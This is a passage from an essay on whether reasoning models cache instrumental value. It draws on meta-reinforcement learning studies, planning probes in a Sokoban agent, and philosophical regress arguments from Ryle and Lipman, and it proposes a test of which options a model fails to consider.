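A later experiment with mice supports the division into slow and fast learning. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, mice chose between options whose payoffs reversed from time to time, and over many sessions they got better at adapting to the reversals. This improvement required changes in the connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Expert mice could adapt from trial to trial without such changes, as the frozen network did, although they still needed the region to be active.

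These results refute premise 3 as a general claim, but they also show what remains stored. Wang and colleagues trained one network on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities always added up to 1. It found the better arm faster than a network trained on unrelated arms, because a loss on one arm was evidence that the other paid out more often. If both arms paid out 10 percent of the time, it would probably still treat losses on one as evidence for the other. It would compute new estimates on every trial, but they would depend on an assumption that was no longer true and that no reward had yet corrected.

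This kind of training also doesn't reliably produce the better procedure. In a version of Harry Harlow's experiments on how monkeys "learn to learn", researchers showed each network two unfamiliar images, only one of which earned a reward, and gave it six trials before switching to a new pair. The best networks needed one trial to find out which image to choose, but only 14 of the 50 trained networks reached that level.

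### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Wang and colleagues relied mainly on behaviour, but a large enough set of stored rules might produce the same behaviour as a planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans in an agent's activations. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent was a recurrent network with no explicit model of the game. It performed three rounds of internal computation before each move and was trained with a model-free algorithm on 250 million moves.

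Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it did. They first trained simple probes to predict two things about every square of the grid. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". A probe that read only the 32 activations for a square did far better than one that read the board itself, so the agent had apparently worked out these predictions for its own use.

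Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like a plan, with connected paths running from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch the plan grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In some examples, the agent planned a direct route, abandoned it because it was blocked, and found a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans became steadily more accurate.

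Next, they tested whether the plans affected behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then altered its activations to represent "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent switched to the long route in 90 to 99 percent of levels, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28 to 34 percent after random changes of similar size. Getting it to push a box along the longer route was harder, and worked in 56 to 81 percent of levels, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random changes.

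The plans also appeared at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The copies whose plans the probes could read most accurately also tended to gain the most from extra thinking time.

There is strong evidence that the agent represents future moves and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates its plans rests more on selected examples. The network also suited the game unusually well, since each square of the grid had its own place in the activations. The researchers found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A language model may or may not plan this way when it reasons.

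One such agent is enough for the argument about levels of caching. In some test levels, walls appeared or disappeared during play, and the agent revised its route without any retraining. Its policy was fully amortized, but its routes still depended on where the walls were. It always performed three rounds of computation before each move, however easy the level, and got more time only when the researchers held it still.

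### Deciding how to decide

The case of the look-first agent suggested a further difficulty. If a good conclusion requires a good procedure, an agent seems to need a procedure for choosing procedures, and another for choosing that one. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin notes that any decision raises questions such as whether one has thought of enough alternatives and which decision rule to apply. Answering them is also a decision, so it raises the same questions again. In daily life, people stop after a finite number of levels, and Lin asks what makes it rational to stop. Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) addresses the prior question of whether there is a regress problem at all.

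An endless series is not necessarily a fault. *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas* (Wieland, 2010) treats deriving an infinite series as one step of a regress argument and showing that the result is unacceptable as another, which needs its own premises. We can ask why a model used a particular procedure, then ask the same about the answer, and so on. This would prevent the model from reasoning only if it had to finish answering these questions before it could begin.

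Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked a theory of human intelligence that has this consequence. According to the theory, people act intelligently only if they first consider the right rules. But people can consider rules well or badly. To do it well, they would first have to consider rules about considering rules, and so on, so no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any to lend.

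Ryle illustrated the point with a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he cannot tell which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A maxim about choosing maxims would not help, because he would have to know how to apply that too. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do things comes before knowing truths about how to do them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that by "knowing how" he meant the ability to act intelligently without considering such maxims.

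If Ryle is right, the regress ends in an ability that a person simply exercises. Such an ability is very different from a stored verdict, because a good chess player finds moves in positions she has never seen. Philosophers still dispute Ryle's larger conclusion. In *Regarding a Regress*, Cath (2013) argues that no regress argument succeeds against the view Ryle opposed, including a new one he constructs as the most plausible version. The level argument does not depend on this dispute, because a network computes its next token from its input whether or not we describe its ability as knowledge of truths.

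Economists face a version of the same problem when they explain imperfect choices by assuming that people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding it, then use the best decision procedure available. Lipman (1991) pointed out in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* that this looks inconsistent, because someone who cannot easily find the best action probably cannot easily find the best procedure either.

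In an example based on Lipman's, a person can take $100 or accept a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The number is in front of him, so he has all the information he needs, but he does not know what it implies. He could guess or try to calculate the answer. If he is unsure whether his calculator can do this, he could buy a book of algorithms, but then he would have to decide which algorithm to try. Each way of reducing his uncertainty adds options that he may be uncertain about.

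Lipman proved that this expansion eventually reaches a fixed point, a set of options that includes every way the person could refine his view of the options in it. Reaching it may take levels beyond the infinite sequence of one, two, three and so on. But the person doesn't have to work through these levels, which the economist uses only to describe him. He just picks the option in the complete set that seems best to him. In this sense, a person with limited reasoning can choose the best procedure without contradiction.

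In the theorem, "best" means only best according to the person's perceptions before he has calculated anything. Lipman calls these perceptions "gut-level" and takes them as given, but they can be badly wrong. The proof shows that a suitable set of options exists, but not how to construct it, and Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. So something remains unexamined at the end of the regress, however many levels the description includes.

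*Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (Harris, 2021) offers a more practical way to stop. Every decision is forced, because a person must either act now or choose to keep deliberating. Harris's advice is "when forced, do your best". The always-ask agent is in much the same position at each token. It must either write another line about access or get on with the task, so nobody can reasonably demand that it complete an infinite review first.

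The regress is therefore logically harmless, and ends in a procedure that the agent follows. It can still do practical harm, because that procedure may be a bad one. In a reasoning model, GRPO partly addresses this by favouring the more successful ways of starting a problem. But which ways it favours depends on the training problems, and they can become outdated when the problems change.

### Three readings of the conclusion

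After these corrections, the claim that recomputation moves caching up a level could still mean three different things. One is the trivial point that every reasoner starts from some procedure it did not reason its way to. Ryle's chess player does this, and so does the ideal decision-maker in the penicillin example, who follows a fixed formula but stores no value for the drug. This reading implies nothing about whether a reasoner stores instrumental value, since a fixed procedure can calculate the value of every means from scratch.

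The claim that recomputation only moves caching up a level is too strong if it means that reasoned conclusions are as rigid as stored ones. If they were, an agent would have a fixed estimate of how useful each means is, and no fact in its prompt could change what it did. The always-request agent is like this, and some real models came close on particular tasks, such as the puzzles about infertile rabbits. But the always-ask agent drops its request as soon as access becomes useless, and the Sokoban agent and Wang and colleagues' network show that training can produce this kind of flexibility. A policy shaped by training is not necessarily rigid, so rigidity has to be tested for in each model and task.

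The substantive reading is that stored procedures limit which means a model considers and when it stops thinking. Within those limits, the model can still work out the answer from present facts. If K is the set of options that the procedure brings up and V(a) is the present worth of option a, the limits cost the agent

loss = (highest V(a) among all options) − (highest V(a) among the options in K)

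Suppose the always-ask agent has to find last year's sales figures. It asks whether access would help, then compares searching the shared drive (worth 6) with piecing the figures together from the attached documents (worth 4). It correctly chooses the drive. If it learns that the drive is out of date, so that searching it is worth only 1, it switches to the documents at once. But a colleague compiled the figures and could send them immediately, which would be worth 9. The agent never considers asking her because its first question is about files. It therefore loses 3 points in the original situation and 5 after the drive goes out of date, even though it evaluates both of the plans it considers correctly.

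A stopping rule can have the same effect. If the agent would have thought of the colleague as its fourth option but stops at the first workable plan, it never considers her. More time would help this agent, but not one that would spend the time comparing folders.

On this reading, the instrumental value that training stored persists when a model starts to reason, but it changes from an estimate of how useful a means is into a tendency to consider that means. The always-ask agent has no settled view on whether access is worth having for a given task, but past rewards have trained it to consider access first. Rejecting access does not remove that tendency, even if the agent does so in a thousand separate conversations.

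The best evidence for this pattern comes from studies of people. When planning a meal after imaginary dental surgery, people mostly thought of dishes they generally liked. Cushman and Morris found that past reward similarly affects which goals people choose. The evidence from reasoning models is less direct. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids and R1's long reasoning about unsolvable problems both fit the pattern, but neither result measures which options a model failed to consider.

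The limits also need not be strict. A reasoning model samples its text, so it may mention the colleague in one plan out of 50, and a user who asks for five other ways to get the figures will probably see her mentioned. Shortlists are also often useful, as they were for the simulated agents of Morris, Phillips and colleagues.

Researchers could test the substantive reading by changing one fact at a time. In some prompts, they would mention that the shared drive is out of date, which makes a plan the model normally considers less useful. In others, they would mention that the person who compiled the figures is at her desk, which makes a plan the model normally overlooks worth considering. They would first need to confirm that the model chooses to contact her when someone lists that option for it. If the model readily abandons the drive but still rarely considers contacting her, it is making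 a new choice from a stored list of options. If it responds equally well to both facts, the list is no more cached than the choice, and training stored something closer to the calculator's method than to the table on the wall.
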